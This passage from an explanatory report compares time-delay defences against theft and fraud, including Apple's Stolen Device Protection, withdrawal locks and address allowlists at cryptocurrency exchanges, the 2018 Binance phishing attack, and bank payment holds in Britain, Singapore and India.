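The feature also does not lock apps that have no protection of their own. CyberGuy's *Stolen Device Protection in latest iOS 17.3 update protects your iPhone* warns that a thief with the passcode can still read the owner's email. Many other services send password-reset links by email or text message, so the thief can use the phone to take over accounts that Apple does not control.

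This matters for the Minneapolis method, in which an accomplice took an unlocked phone and sent money through payment apps. The new scan should stop him if the app requires a password from the Keychain, but he can still send money if the app opens without one. Since September 2024, owners have been able to make individual apps require a scan to open, and with Stolen Device Protection on, the passcode does not work as a substitute. Owners have to choose which apps to lock.

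A delay on changing the password also doesn't stop a thief from reading what is on the phone. The Journal interviewed a man who kept photos of his passport, driving licence and health insurance papers on his phone, and the thief used them to steal his identity. He got his Apple Account back, but the thief probably still had the photos.

Thieves have continued to empty accounts. The Metropolitan Police's *Met urges Londoners to protect their phones from financial fraudsters*, from July 2025, describes gangs who used stolen phones to clear out bank accounts and take out loans. The police did not say which phones these were or how they had been set up, so the cases do not show that Apple's feature failed. The cases suggest that thieves wanted the money at least as much as the Apple Account.

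### What it costs honest owners

Most owners rarely change their password or passcode, and they don't have to wait when they do it at home. But the phone can misclassify a location. Fleishman works from home, but several times his phone treated the house as unfamiliar and applied the extra checks. It had also listed a convenience store as a significant location, though he had only parked near it and never gone in. The first kind of error makes an honest owner wait an hour, and the second could remove the protection in a place where she needs it, if the phone then treats the store as familiar.

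Face scans can fail too. Gary Davis, a senior legal director at Apple, told the MPs that his wife had dropped her iPhone on a pebble and broken its face camera. She had to go home, where the phone would accept her passcode. An owner who is travelling may be days from a familiar location. Tsai's *Stolen Device Protection May Protect You From Accessing Your Own Device* includes a complaint that an owner whom Face ID no longer recognises, after surgery for example, must erase and restore the phone to regain full access. Since going home was enough for Davis's wife, this probably applies mainly to people who have chosen "Always" or whose phones do not recognise their homes.

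The delay also complicates repairs. Staff at the New Hampshire help desk cannot take common steps, such as signing an owner out of her account and back in, until the hour has passed, so they ask visitors to turn the feature off at least an hour before arriving. They also found that removing a work email account from Apple's Mail app starts the delay, although Apple's examples do not mention this. When Apple prepared to turn the feature on for everyone, readers of MacRumors' *iOS 26.4 Enables Stolen Device Protection by Default for All iPhones* predicted similar problems for people trading in old phones.

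An owner who follows the advice to switch the protection off before a visit travels there with an unprotected phone and may forget to turn the feature on again. Like the pharmacists who left their safes open, she is avoiding a delay that gets in the way of ordinary work.

### From opt-in to default

The feature was optional for its first two years. Davis told the MPs that Apple wanted owners to understand how their phones would behave in unfamiliar places before turning it on. Apple prompted people to enable it when they updated their phones, and by June 2025 more than 55 per cent of eligible devices in Britain had it on, according to Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025). That is high for an optional security feature, but almost half of those phones still lacked the delay. Some people chose not to use it. Gruber wrote in 2023 that he would probably leave it off because an owner who keeps her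 passcode secret is safe without it.

In March 2026 the Metropolitan Police called on phone makers to turn on anti-theft protection by default, according to Hello Rayo's *Met team up with Apple and launch special operation*. Apple released iOS 26.4 on 24 March, and the update turned on Stolen Device Protection for all consumers who installed it, according to Thurrott's *Apple Releases iOS 26.4.1 and iPadOS 26.4.1*. Fleishman could find no confirmation of this from Apple and wondered whether some owners had unknowingly agreed to a prompt. Apple's support page says only that the feature "might be turned on by default". 9to5Mac's *Stolen Device Protection now enabled by default for enterprise devices* reports that Apple did confirm the change for phones managed by businesses, which came with the next update.

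The new default protects people who never open the settings, probably including many who had never heard of passcode theft. It also means some owners will first learn of the delay when they urgently need to change something.

### Whether it has reduced losses

Nobody has published figures on how much money Stolen Device Protection has saved or how many account takeovers it has prevented. Fleishman found no comprehensive police data on passcode thefts, and Apple has released none. In its evidence to the MPs, Apple gave the share of phones with the feature but no figures on losses.

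The closest evidence of a result comes from London. The Metropolitan Police's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* reports 14,000 fewer phone thefts and robberies between June 2025 and May 2026 than in the previous twelve months, a fall of 18 per cent. In Westminster, they fell 45.8 per cent over the first five months of 2026. TechRadar's *'This is going to make a massive difference'* suggests that the new default has probably made a big difference.

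That is doubtful because the default was in place for only about the last ten weeks of the twelve months. The Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft* reported that phone theft in London had already fallen by 12 per cent in 2025, and credited a year of targeted policing. The city had also doubled the number of officers in the West End, where thieves were most active.

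Another change by Apple could explain part of the fall. Apple found a way to block the illicit software that criminals had been using to reset stolen iPhones and sell them abroad as new. Sir Mark Rowley, head of the Metropolitan Police, said that thieves had not managed to reset "the vast majority" of phones stolen in recent weeks (9to5Mac, *Apple working with British police to tackle iPhone theft*). The block makes a stolen phone worth less to any thief, including one who never learned the passcode. Rowley's force has also asked phone makers for time delays on resets, according to The National's *Tech giants given police deadline on plan to make stolen phones impossible* (2026), but these would be separate from the delay on account changes.

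The London figures count stolen phones, but Apple designed the one-hour delay to stop a thief from taking over the account after the theft. The number of thefts could fall without any drop in the number of bank accounts emptied, or stay level while account takeovers became rare.

With the feature on, a thief away from the phone's familiar places can no longer change the Apple Account password with the passcode alone, so the takeover that the Journal described should fail. It is harder to guess how much less money victims lose, because payment apps were central to the Minneapolis thefts and many can work without the Apple Account. Apple could probably measure the feature's effect by comparing account takeovers on stolen phones before and after March 2026. That would be a fairer test than comparing owners who chose the feature with owners who did not, since people who turn on a security setting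 are likely to be more careful with their passcodes.

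## Withdrawal locks and approved addresses at cryptocurrency exchanges

Apple's one-hour delay covers changes to an account but not most payments. Cryptocurrency exchanges, which are companies where people buy, sell and store coins such as bitcoin, delay payments as well. An exchange usually keeps customers' coins in wallets that it controls, so a customer who wants to withdraw coins has to ask the exchange to send them to an address, a string of characters that identifies the receiving wallet.

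The exchange then announces the transfer to a network of computers that jointly record who owns what. Once the network has confirmed the transfer by adding it to the record, the exchange cannot reverse it. A bank that learns of a fraud an hour later can ask the receiving bank to return the money, but no bank controls a thief's wallet. The exchange therefore has to stop the thief before it sends the coins. It can easily make him wait, because it chooses when to send them.

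Some tokens are an exception because the companies that issue them can freeze them. In October 2026, hackers stole $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest exchange, according to BNN Bloomberg's *World’s biggest crypto heist* (2026). Issuers froze billions of dollars' worth of the stolen tokens, but about $2.4 billion in bitcoin and ether might remain out of reach, according to IBTimes UK's *Binance Rocked by $6.3B Crypto Heist as Hackers Drain Wallets* (2026). Nobody can freeze bitcoin or ether because no company issues them. Delays on customers' accounts do not address this kind of theft, because the hackers took the coins from the exchange itself.

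### Locks after a security change

Many exchanges block all withdrawals for a day or two after someone changes an account's security settings. Suppose a thief takes over a woman's email or phone number and uses it to reset her exchange password. He can then log in but can't withdraw any coins. When the woman finds that her old password no longer works, or reads a message about the change, she can ask the exchange to freeze the account. If nobody objects, withdrawals resume when the lock ends.

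Binance (2020) locks withdrawals for 24 to 48 hours after changes such as a new password, and tells customers it cannot end the lock early. CoinCola, a smaller exchange, blocks withdrawals for 24 hours after a change of phone number, email address, login password or payment password, according to its *What to do if I can't withdraw coins after changing payment password*.

Binance.US, a separate exchange for American customers, locks withdrawals for 48 hours after a password change or a reset of the second factor, the code or device that confirms a login. A change of email address locks them for 120 hours, according to Binance.US's *Why can't I withdraw?*. The longer wait makes sense because a thief who switches the account to his own email address also receives any later warnings, so the owner may take longer to notice.

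Binance.US is not consistent about these terms. A security settings page gives 24 hours for a password change, while a help page on second factors describes a lock that lasts 48 hours or until "confirmation of the security modification". If a thief could supply that confirmation himself, D might shrink to a few minutes.

An owner can also trigger the lock deliberately. If she suspects that a thief knows her Binance password, she can change it, and the exchange then blocks all withdrawals from her account, even by a thief who is still logged in. R is then a minute or two, and she doesn't have to wait for customer support.

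### Delays on new addresses

An address allowlist restricts an account to sending coins to approved addresses. A thief who gets into the account has to add his own address before he can steal anything, and the exchange delays withdrawals to each new address.

A help page from Coinbase describes how this works on Coinbase Exchange, its platform for professional traders. When a customer turns on the allowlist and adds an address, nobody can send coins to that address for 48 hours. A countdown appears beside it, and the account owner can delete the address during that time. Coinbase's emails about the address book also contain a link that freezes the account.

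At Gemini, an American exchange, customers who turn on Withdrawal Protection must wait seven days before withdrawing to a new address. That would give the hypothetical camper described earlier, who needed 48 hours and 15 minutes, enough time to notice and respond. Other exchanges have shorter delays. MaiCoin's *Withdrawal locking period FAQ* describes an optional, fixed 24-hour delay.

A week's delay is less of a burden than it sounds, because an honest customer waits only once per address. If she moves coins to her own wallet every month, she waits only before the first transfer. The delay mostly affects people who send coins to a new address, which a thief has to do.

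For accounts with several users, Gemini replaces the waiting period with approval by a second administrator or manager, according to its *What is an Approved Address*. This is quicker, and a thief with one person's password still cannot add an address alone. An individual customer has no colleague to approve the address, so she has to rely on the waiting period.

The delay may also help in authorised scams. After a data breach, Coinbase warned customers by letter that it never phones people to tell them to move their funds to a particular destination. A customer who believes a caller posing as Coinbase will add the address herself, but a 48-hour wait gives her time to mention it to someone before the coins can leave.

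### Delaying the off switch

An allowlist doesn't protect an account if a thief can turn it off immediately. Suppose a thief logs in to a woman's account and finds that new addresses can't receive withdrawals for seven days. If he can disable the allowlist at once, he can send the coins to his own wallet a minute later. The rule would then delay him by only a minute, even though the owner has waited a week for every address she added.

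To prevent a hijacker from disabling approved addresses immediately, Gemini delays the change for seven days, during which the owner can cancel it. Gemini's *How do I disable approved addresses* gives the same period for customers in Britain and the European Union.

The delay on the off switch has to be as long as the delay it protects. A thief can either wait for his new address or wait for the allowlist to go off, and he will choose whichever is quicker. If the first takes D₁ and the second D₂, the owner really has

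D = min(D₁, D₂).

| Invented case, thief logs in at 9 on Monday | Wait for a new address | Wait to turn the allowlist off | Coins can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch works at once | 7 days | none | Monday at 9 |
| Off switch takes a day | 7 days | 1 day | Tuesday at 9 |
| Periods match, as at Gemini | 7 days | 7 days | following Monday at 9 |

Coinbase Exchange also matches the two periods, at 48 hours each. Coinbase International Exchange takes 24 hours to turn off its allowlist, according to Coinbase's *How to turn on/off address whitelisting*. Onramp Bitcoin, a custody company, requires a video check and a wait of five business days before it removes any of its optional protections, according to its *How do I deactivate a Guardian setting?*. A thief with the right password must then also impersonate the owner on video, although good fake video could make that easier than it used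 to be.

Cancelling the thief's request does not remove him from the account, so the owner also needs to change her password and end his session.

### What the locks miss

A thief who has a customer's password and code, for example from a fake login site, can log in without changing her security settings. The lock that follows a security change then never starts, so D is zero unless she also uses an allowlist. A hijacked AI agent that is already logged in would also avoid this lock.

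The allowlist still allows immediate withdrawals to addresses the owner approved earlier. This is usually harmless, since a thief gains nothing by sending coins to the owner's own wallet. But if one approved address belongs to the owner's account at a second exchange, and that account has the same password, the thief can send the coins there without delay and try to withdraw them from that account.

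Turning on an allowlist can approve a thief's address. When a Coinbase Exchange customer turns hers on, every address already saved in her address book becomes usable immediately. For the next eight hours, she can add more addresses without a wait and can also turn the allowlist off at once. This lets an honest customer set up her list in one sitting. But if she turns it on because she suspects an intruder, he may already have saved his address, or he can add it during those eight hours. Gemini also leaves addresses saved earlier usable. A worried owner is therefore safer if she changes her password and checks her saved addresses before turning on the allowlist.

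Coinbase is moving customers of its main service to a design without this gap. Its older vaults were separate balances, and every withdrawal from them needed confirmation from two email accounts and then a 48-hour wait. The replacement, transfer protection, covers the whole balance and can delay every outgoing transfer above an amount the owner chooses, or require other people's approval, according to Coinbase's *Vaults*. Coinbase makes changes to the settings "subject to existing settings", which suggests that the delay also applies to attempts to shorten it or turn it off. Previously approved addresses are not exempt, so the owner's own routine transfers above the chosen amount are delayed too.

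All these designs apply to withdrawals. Customers can usually keep trading during a lock, and a thief can use trades to move value out of an account without withdrawing anything.

### The Binance attack of March 2018

Binance (2018) published an account of such an attack the day after it happened. The attackers began collecting customers' passwords in early January. Most of the phishing, which uses fake messages and sites to steal credentials, happened around 22 February. The fake sites' web addresses looked like binance.com except for a small dot under two of the letters.

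The attackers then logged in to each account and created a trading API key, a code that lets a program use the account without logging in through the website. Many customers create one so that software can trade for them. The attackers did nothing more until 7 March.

At 14:58 UTC that day, the attackers used the keys to spend the victims' bitcoin on Viacoin (VIA), a coin with so few buyers and sellers that a burst of buying quickly drives up its price. They had already put VIA into 31 other accounts and were offering it for sale at the peak price. When a victim's account bought from one of these accounts, the victim's bitcoin moved to the attackers in what looked like an ordinary trade.

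Suppose a coin normally sells for $1, and a thief offers 1,000 of them at $100 each, then uses a victim's account to buy them all. The victim pays $100,000 for coins worth $1,000, and the thief gains $99,000. Because he withdraws nothing from her account, neither an allowlist nor a withdrawal lock on it would stop him. He can then withdraw the money from his own account, where no password change has triggered a lock.

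The attack took two minutes. The attackers immediately tried to withdraw the bitcoin from the 31 accounts, but Binance's automatic risk system had detected the strange trading and halted all withdrawals. No coins left the exchange, and Binance froze the VIA the attackers had deposited. It later offered a $250,000 reward for information about the attackers (Help Net Security, *Binance offers $250,000 for info about hackers who targeted its users*, 2018).

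Binance announced that all funds were safe, but this was true only in that no coins had left the exchange. One customer told Motherboard that his balance had fallen from 0.55 to 0.04 bitcoin, a loss of about $5,000, and that he had received only some Viacoin in exchange. Changpeng Zhao, then Binance's chief executive, had promised on Twitter to reverse the irregular trades, but the next day the company said it could not reverse some of them because the sellers were not the attackers. These sellers were presumably ordinary customers who had happened to sell at a high price.

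The halt worked because it was triggered by suspicious trading rather than by a change to one customer's account. It came too late for victims whose bitcoin had gone to other traders, because they had lost it before any withdrawal. It would have been better to act when the attackers created the keys. The attackers waited about two weeks before using the accounts they phished around 22 February, so a 48-hour delay on new keys would have expired long before the attack. But a clear warning would have given owners many days to delete a key they had not made.

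Trading keys are still a risk. In November 2026, Binance and another exchange, Deribit, removed keys connected to SignalPlus, an outside trading service, after Zhao warned of a possible security problem (Smith, 2026, *Binance, Deribit Cut SignalPlus API Access After Security Warning*). Nobody had confirmed the cause or whether customers had lost money. The same month, Coinbase introduced controls that let customers pause AI agents and set limits on their trading.

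### Locks against physical coercion

Some criminals threaten cryptocurrency owners in person instead of stealing their passwords. The industry calls this a wrench attack. The *2025 Skynet Wrench Attacks Report* from CertiK, a blockchain security company, counted 72 verified cases worldwide in 2025, 75 per cent more than in 2024. Kidnapping was the most common method, physical assaults rose by 250 per cent, and Europe had more than 40 per cent of the cases.

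The 72 crimes are far fewer than the thousands of account takeovers reported to the FBI, but their victims can lose far more than money. The real total is probably higher, since victims have reasons not to tell anyone that they own a lot of cryptocurrency. Some of the increase could come from closer attention to these crimes.

Binance introduced Withdraw Protection in May 2026. Ada Derana's *Binance Introduces “Withdraw Protection,” a New User-Controlled Security Feature for Asset Protection* (2026) reproduces the company's announcement. The feature lets account owners lock their own withdrawals for one to seven days, for instance before travelling somewhere risky. They can choose a lock that they can end early using both an authenticator app, which generates login codes, and a physical security key, or a strict lock that they cannot end early.

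Binance promises that it cannot override the lock period either. Otherwise, a kidnapper could make the account holder phone customer support and plead an emergency. TodayOnChain's *Binance is launching a withdrawal lock to help deter crypto wrench attacks*, a summary of a CoinDesk report, adds that the lock remains subject to orders from law enforcement. The default is a strict two-day lock, according to *CRYPTO THEFT*, a post on Binance's website by a customer, DivineBNB.

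The strict version, which does not allow early unlocking, is the better defence. If early unlocking is allowed and the owner carries her phone and security key, a kidnapper can force her to use both. If she leaves the key at home, he has a reason to take her there.

Binance's lock counts down from the moment the owner sets it, while Gemini's delay starts when someone asks to add an address. If an owner locks her Binance account for seven days and a kidnapper seizes her on the sixth, he may have to wait only one more day. At Gemini, if she had no other approved addresses, he would have to wait a full week after making her add his. But Binance's lock, unlike Gemini's delay, also blocks withdrawals to addresses she approved earlier.

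In a kidnapping, N is zero because the owner knows about the attack from the start. R is the time until she escapes or someone else raises the alarm. A lock can still deter an attacker who expects to be paid within minutes, as a time-delay safe deters a shop robber. But a kidnapper can wait in a private house instead of a public shop. A two-day lock could lead him to choose someone else, or to hold his victim for two more days while her family looks for her. If she tells him about the lock, he may refuse to believe her, like the man in the Texas phone shop. It is unclear how often locks shorten these crimes and how often they prolong them.

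Revolut, a banking app, uses a design closer to Apple's. When a customer is away from her trusted locations and makes a transfer above a limit she has set, Revolut asks for a face or fingerprint scan. It then delays the payment by 30 minutes, one hour or six hours, whichever she chose beforehand. After the delay, she has one hour to confirm the payment a second time.

Owners who keep coins in their own wallets cannot use an exchange's lock, and CertiK describes attackers who use violence to extract the secret keys to such wallets. The security researcher Lukasz Olejnik describes two protections for these owners. A time lock delays a transfer, and a multisignature wallet requires several keys, for example two out of three, which the owner can keep in different places. A common approach is to protect most of the coins and keep a small amount ready for everyday spending, which the owner can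 also hand over to an attacker.

### Whether the locks reduce losses

There appear to be no published figures on how much money these locks have saved. Exchanges could count the new addresses and password changes that customers cancel as fraudulent during a delay, and the coins held in those accounts, but the help pages that explain the rules include no such figures.

The best evidence for the locks is indirect. Binance says a halt on withdrawals in 2018 kept attackers' bitcoin inside the exchange, but that was not a routine lock on one account. The reasoning behind the locks is also strong. A thief who must wait a week before he can use a new address will fail if the owner reads her email in that time and cancels. Nobody outside the exchanges knows how many thieves face that situation. The allowlists at Gemini, Coinbase Exchange and MaiCoin are optional, as Apple's delay was at first, so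 the customers who use them are probably more careful than those who don't, and a simple comparison of the two groups' losses would be misleading.

### What they cost in a falling market

Cryptocurrency prices can change a lot in a few days, which may worry an owner who cannot lift a withdrawal lock. If the exchange allows trading during the lock, she can sell her coins there and withdraw the proceeds later, as long as there is a buyer. Binance.US lets customers trade during its 48-hour lock. When a customer in a hurry complained about CoinCola's 24-hour lock, support staff told him that he could sell his coins or wait.

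The lock does more harm if she needs the coins elsewhere. Suppose she has borrowed money from another company and pledged bitcoin as security. The price drops, and the lender demands more bitcoin within a day. She has plenty at her exchange, but she changed her password that morning and cannot withdraw for 48 hours, so the lender sells her pledged coins at the low price. An experienced trader might therefore put off changing a password in a turbulent week, even if she suspects that someone else knows it.

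A delay also keeps a customer's coins at the exchange when the exchange itself may be unsafe. Binance paused withdrawals on 29 October 2026, according to Brooks (2026) in *Binance Pauses Withdrawals Amid Potential Security Investigation*. The Irish Times' *Cryptocurrency exchange Binance freezes assets after $6.3 billion heist* (2026) linked the suspected hack to a wave of selling. Binance reopened withdrawals in stages and lifted nearly all the remaining restrictions after four weeks, according to Basis Desk's *Binance Restores Withdrawals After $6.3B Exploit* (2026). Over that time, the bitcoin price shown on the two news sites fell by more than a fifth, from about $78,500 to $60,800.

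That was an emergency halt for everyone, much longer than the lock that follows a password change. But if a customer decided to move her coins to her own wallet four days before a similar halt, a seven-day address delay would prevent her from withdrawing them in time, and she would have to wait until the exchange reopened.

Allowing trades during a withdrawal lock spares honest customers most of the market risk, but it also allows the method that the attackers used in 2018. An exchange could prevent this by blocking all trades during the lock, but then every customer who changed her password would have to hold her coins for a day or two, whatever happened to the price. Blocking only trades far from the recent market price would restrict her much less and would still stop a thief from making her account pay $100 for a $1 coin.

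## Bank holds on new payees and suspicious payments

A bank can sometimes get a payment back, which a cryptocurrency exchange usually cannot, but only while the money is still in the receiving account. Instant payments leave very little time for this, because a fraudster in India can receive a transfer almost at once and send it on to other accounts before the victim has contacted anyone. *Exploring safeguards in digital payments to curb frauds* (2026), a discussion paper from the Reserve Bank of India, the country's central bank, says that victims who try to recover their money face a slow process and low recovery rates.

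The paper cites data from India's cybercrime reporting portal, where reported frauds involving digital payments rose from 260,000 in 2021, worth ₹5.5 billion, to 2.8 million in 2025, worth ₹229 billion. Digital payments also grew quickly, and more victims may have learned of the portal, so the risk per payment probably rose less than these totals suggest. The central bank considers account takeover a negligible part of the problem. In most cases, a fraudster tricked the customer into making the payment herself.

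Some countries also required banks by law to handle payments quickly. Until October 2024, a British bank had to process or refuse a payment by the end of the next business day, according to the UK government's *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*. A bank that became suspicious on a Monday afternoon had until the end of Tuesday to reach the customer. If it couldn't reach them, it had to either refuse a payment that might be genuine or send the money.

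### Waits, holds and name checks

A bank can impose a fixed wait on every customer who does a certain thing, such as adding a new payee. The bank doesn't have to detect anything, so a thief can't avoid the wait by making his payment look ordinary. The drawback is that nearly all the customers it delays are honest. Some banks instead set a low limit on what a customer can send to a new payee at first.

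A hold on suspicion applies only to a payment the bank thinks may be fraudulent. Most customers avoid the delay, but if the bank misses the fraud, it doesn't hold the payment and D is zero.

A name check involves no delay. Before a customer pays, her bank shows her the name on the receiving account or warns her that it differs from the one she typed. British banks call this Confirmation of Payee. According to EY's *Payments Vision 2028*, India required a name look-up for two of its main bank-transfer systems by April 2025 to prevent misdirected payments.

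A name check should also catch a fraudster who sends a homeowner her builder's invoice with the account number changed, because the name on the account is unlikely to be the builder's. It does little against account takeover, because the thief knows the name on the account he is paying and can type it correctly. A scammer can likewise give his victim the right name, or invent a reason why the name doesn't match.

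Many countries combine these tools. According to the Reserve Bank of India, the Swedish Bankers' Association announced a package in May 2024 that included cooling-off periods, extra confirmation for new payees and limits on unusually large payments. The association left the details to each bank.

### The British rule

HM Treasury's *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) extended how long banks in Britain can hold a suspicious payment. Since 30 October 2024, a bank has been able to hold one until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order. The old limit was the end of the next business day, so the government describes the change as allowing up to 72 more hours.

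The extension can be longer in calendar days because weekends do not count. If a customer ordered a transfer on a Thursday, the old rule required her bank to decide by the end of Friday. Now the bank may have until the end of the following Wednesday.

The bank can use the extra time only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer used fraud or dishonesty to bring about the payment. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, which is Friday in this example. It may then delay the payment in order to contact the customer or others, such as the police or the receiving bank, and decide whether to go ahead.

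The rule covers sterling payments within the United Kingdom that the payer has authorised, but not card payments that the payee initiates. This scope fits scams in which the victim authorises the payment, but it is less clear how the rule would treat a payment by a hijacked AI agent.

Unless doing so would be unlawful, the bank must tell the customer that it has delayed the payment, why, and what it needs from her to decide. It must tell her as soon as possible and no later than the end of the next business day.

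The bank must also cover any charges or interest the customer incurs because of the delay, whether or not it eventually makes the payment.

The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains how the regulator expects banks to use this power. Reasonable grounds require an objective basis in fact, which is more than speculation but less than knowledge. An unusual payment is not necessarily suspicious, since people with regular spending habits occasionally make large purchases such as a car. The bank can investigate such a payment, but it needs more evidence before it can use the longer delay.

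An earlier draft of the guidance listed risk factors and types of fraud. Many firms objected that the list would go out of date and would push banks to delay any payment that matched an item on it. Others wanted to keep the list because they thought it would protect legitimate payments. The regulator removed it, which gives banks more discretion but makes it harder for customers to predict when a bank will stop a payment.

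Under the guidance, banks should also make the payment as soon as they are satisfied that they should, rather than routinely waiting until the fourth day. The money should stay in the customer's account and keep earning interest, but she can't spend it. The regulator thinks a bank will probably need staff she can speak to in real time, in a branch or by phone. It wants the bank to explain its suspicions clearly enough for her to understand the risk, unless the bank comes to suspect she is involved in the fraud.

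Banks have a financial reason to use the power. Since 7 October 2024, British banks have had to refund many scam victims, so a bank that stops a scam payment may avoid the cost of a refund. Banks also have reason not to delay every payment, because they need evidence to justify a delay and must cover any resulting charges.

### House buyers and fintech firms

Banks owe customers only limited compensation for delaying a payment. The Financial Conduct Authority gives the example of a customer whose credit card payment arrives late because her bank delayed it. The bank must refund the interest and charges on the card, but it owes her nothing if the delay makes her miss a profitable investment.

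Suppose a woman has to pay the balance on a flat by Friday, and her bank holds the payment until Tuesday. If the seller charges her interest for the late payment, the bank should cover it. But if the seller cancels and sells the flat to someone else, the rule does not require the bank to compensate her for losing it. A bank would expect to see a large payment to a new payee in a home purchase, but also in many scams. She can reduce the risk of a hold by telling the bank about the purchase in advance, although a scam victim might do the same.

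Open banking lets a company start a payment directly from a customer's bank account with her consent, for example when she pays an online shop. Companies that rely on it also complained about holds. If the customer's bank holds the payment, the shop may think she has cancelled and not send the goods, then receive the money days later. The company that started the payment cannot cancel it and may have to wait four days to learn what happened.

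Some of these companies asked the regulator to exempt open-banking payments, or at least to make banks notify them of a hold at the same time as the customer. Other respondents said further notices would add to the time pressure on banks, especially small ones, and might alert a customer who was involved in a fraud. The regulator said its guidance could not exempt a type of payment from the law, and that it had no power to change the rules on cancellation. It declined to require the notices for now, but said banks should treat open-banking payments like any others unless they have objective, documented reasons not to.

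Its reply on exemptions is reasonable, since a scammer could tell a victim to use whichever payment method was exempt. The request for a notice is stronger, because a shop that knew a payment was on hold could keep the order open, and the bank wouldn't have to reveal why it was suspicious.

Larger companies can agree with their bank to opt out of the new power, but consumers, very small businesses and charities cannot. Because these customers cannot waive the delay even when deceived, a fraudster has no reason to ask them to.

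### Breaking the spell

The victim of an authorised scam already knows about the payment, so a hold helps only if it makes her doubt the person she is paying. The British government said its rule would give banks time to "break the spell". Singapore's banks call the wait a "cognitive break".

How long it takes to change a victim's mind depends on the scam. The Reserve Bank of India argues that fraudsters use urgency and sustained pressure to keep victims from thinking, and that even a short delay can interrupt that pressure.

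Suppose a man phones a woman, claims to be a police officer and says she must transfer her savings within ten minutes to avoid arrest. She does, but the bank holds the transfer for an hour. The deadline passes and nobody arrests her. If she hangs up and calls her son, she may realise within half an hour that the call was a trick, while she can still cancel the transfer.

But the scammer may stay on the phone for the whole hour and coach her through the bank's questions. He will find it harder to keep this up for a whole day, because she will sleep and probably talk to someone else. A romance or investment scam may already have lasted months and given the victim many chances to reconsider, so one more day may make little difference.

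The bank's actions during the wait therefore matter as much as the length of the wait. If the bank only tells the victim to be careful, it adds little to warnings she has already ignored. But it may have learned from the receiving bank that other customers have reported the same account, which she doesn't know and the scammer would struggle to explain. The British guidance encourages banks to exchange information about delayed payments, within the limits of data protection law. Respondents pointed out that banks had no shared system for doing so when a customer submits a payment.

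Persuading the victim matters even when the bank can refuse the payment. Respondents warned that a victim who trusts the fraudster may pay through another bank instead. The Financial Conduct Authority confirmed that a bank may use the delay to discourage the victim from doing that.

Banks can also involve someone the scammer has not deceived. In Ireland, a customer can name a trusted contact whom the bank may call if it suspects fraud or cannot reach her, although the contact cannot make decisions about the payment. Some American banks offer a similar service. The contact may recognise a fake romance much sooner than the victim, who may listen to a relative even if she would not listen to the bank.

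Singapore police can also restrict a person's banking if they suspect she is being scammed, according to Singapore Law Watch's *Scam, fraud claims against digital banks in S’pore on the rise*. This can protect a victim whom nobody can convince of the scam. But it also overrides an adult's decision about her own money, so a mistaken restriction is more serious than an unnecessary one-day hold.

### Singapore's 12-hour and 24-hour waits

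Singapore has an older delay aimed mainly at account takeover and a newer one that also covers authorised scams. The older delay applies to digital tokens, the feature of a bank's phone app that approves logins and payments. A thief who tricks a customer into entering her details on a fake website may be able to activate a token on his own phone and then approve payments from her account without contacting her again.

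Banks in Singapore responded to a wave of online phishing by delaying the activation of new tokens by at least 12 hours, according to Rahmat Lim & Partners' *MAS and ABS announce measures to bolster digital banking security*. The Shared Responsibility Framework, a set of duties for banks and phone companies, has included a similar wait since 16 December 2024. Banks must block high-risk actions for 12 hours after someone activates a token, according to Baker McKenzie's *Singapore*, or logs in on a new device, according to Reed Smith's *Singapore to implement shared responsibility framework for phishing scams*.

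The rule Singapore's financial regulator proposed in 2023 would temporarily block actions including adding new payees, raising transaction limits and turning off notifications, according to Rajah & Tann Asia's *Dealing with Digitally Enabled Scams* (2023). Because a thief couldn't turn off notifications during the delay, the owner would still receive the bank's alert. If a thief activated a token at 10 p.m., he couldn't add his own account as a payee until 10 a.m. the next day. An owner who read the alert at 7 a.m. would have three hours to call the bank.

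The Reserve Bank of India says that a first transfer to a new payee also starts Singapore's 12-hour wait, but the law firms' summaries mention only new tokens and devices. In an authorised scam, the victim normally uses her own phone and an existing token, so a wait that starts only with a new token or device would not delay her payment to the scammer.

Singapore's newer delay applies when money leaves an account quickly. Seven major retail banks adopted it for all digital payments on 15 October 2025, according to *Banks to launch enhanced safeguards from 15 October 2025* (Association of Banks in Singapore, 2025). It covers accounts with at least S$50,000 (about US$39,000). If a payment would bring the total withdrawn in 24 hours to more than half the balance, the bank holds that payment and all later ones for 24 hours, or rejects them.

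Suppose a woman has S$80,000 in her account and a scammer persuades her to send S$30,000. That is less than half, so the payment goes through. When she tries to send another S$15,000, the total would reach S$45,000, which is more than half, so the bank stops the second payment. The rule protects the remaining S$50,000 but not the first S$30,000. If the scammer had asked for S$45,000 at once, the bank would have stopped all of it.

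A patient scammer might take exactly half on the first day. The remaining S$40,000 would be below the S$50,000 threshold, so the rule might not protect it the next day, but banks monitor smaller accounts in other ways. They chose the threshold because a lower one would produce too many false alarms, according to the Association of Banks in Singapore's *FAQs On Banks’ Enhanced Fraud Surveillance Safeguards Against Rapid Account Draining* (2025).

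The bank releases a held payment after 24 hours unless the customer cancels it first, through the app or by phone. If the payment is genuine and urgent, she can ask the bank to verify it at a branch, at a cash machine or by phone, depending on the bank.

The notice of a hold appears in the app or on the website where the payment was made. This works for an authorised scam, because the victim is the person using the app. In an account takeover, the thief may see the notice instead of the owner, because it doesn't use an independent channel. The owner then depends on the bank's other alerts.

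Customers cannot approve payees in advance to avoid the hold. Cryptocurrency exchanges allow this, and it works well there because a thief has to wait before using a new address. It would be riskier at banks, since a deceived customer would approve the scammer's account herself. The banks exempt standing orders, other regular payments and bills from recognised organisations from the hold.

When the holds began, some customers wrote to a newspaper asking banks to stop delaying genuine transfers and to exempt transfers to customers' own accounts at other banks. In the official reply to these letters, which Mondo Visione (2025) reproduces, the banks answered the second request by saying that they cannot see who holds an account at another bank. They also defended the hold as a further safeguard against large losses.

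Mondo Visione's later *Written reply to Singapore parliamentary questions* (2026) accepts part of the complaint, acknowledging that a "substantial number" of the payments banks flag are legitimate. A payment induced by a scammer looks much like one the customer chose freely, because the customer makes both herself. An exact figure for false alarms would help people judge whether the holds are worth the trouble.

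### India drops its one-hour lag

India considered a delay that would have applied far more often. In April 2026, the Reserve Bank of India proposed a one-hour delay on transfers of ₹10,000 (roughly $100) or more from individuals and small businesses. During that hour, the customer could cancel the transfer for any reason. If the payment looked suspicious, the bank would explain why and ask the customer to confirm it. Payments to merchants, regular payments and cheques were exempt.

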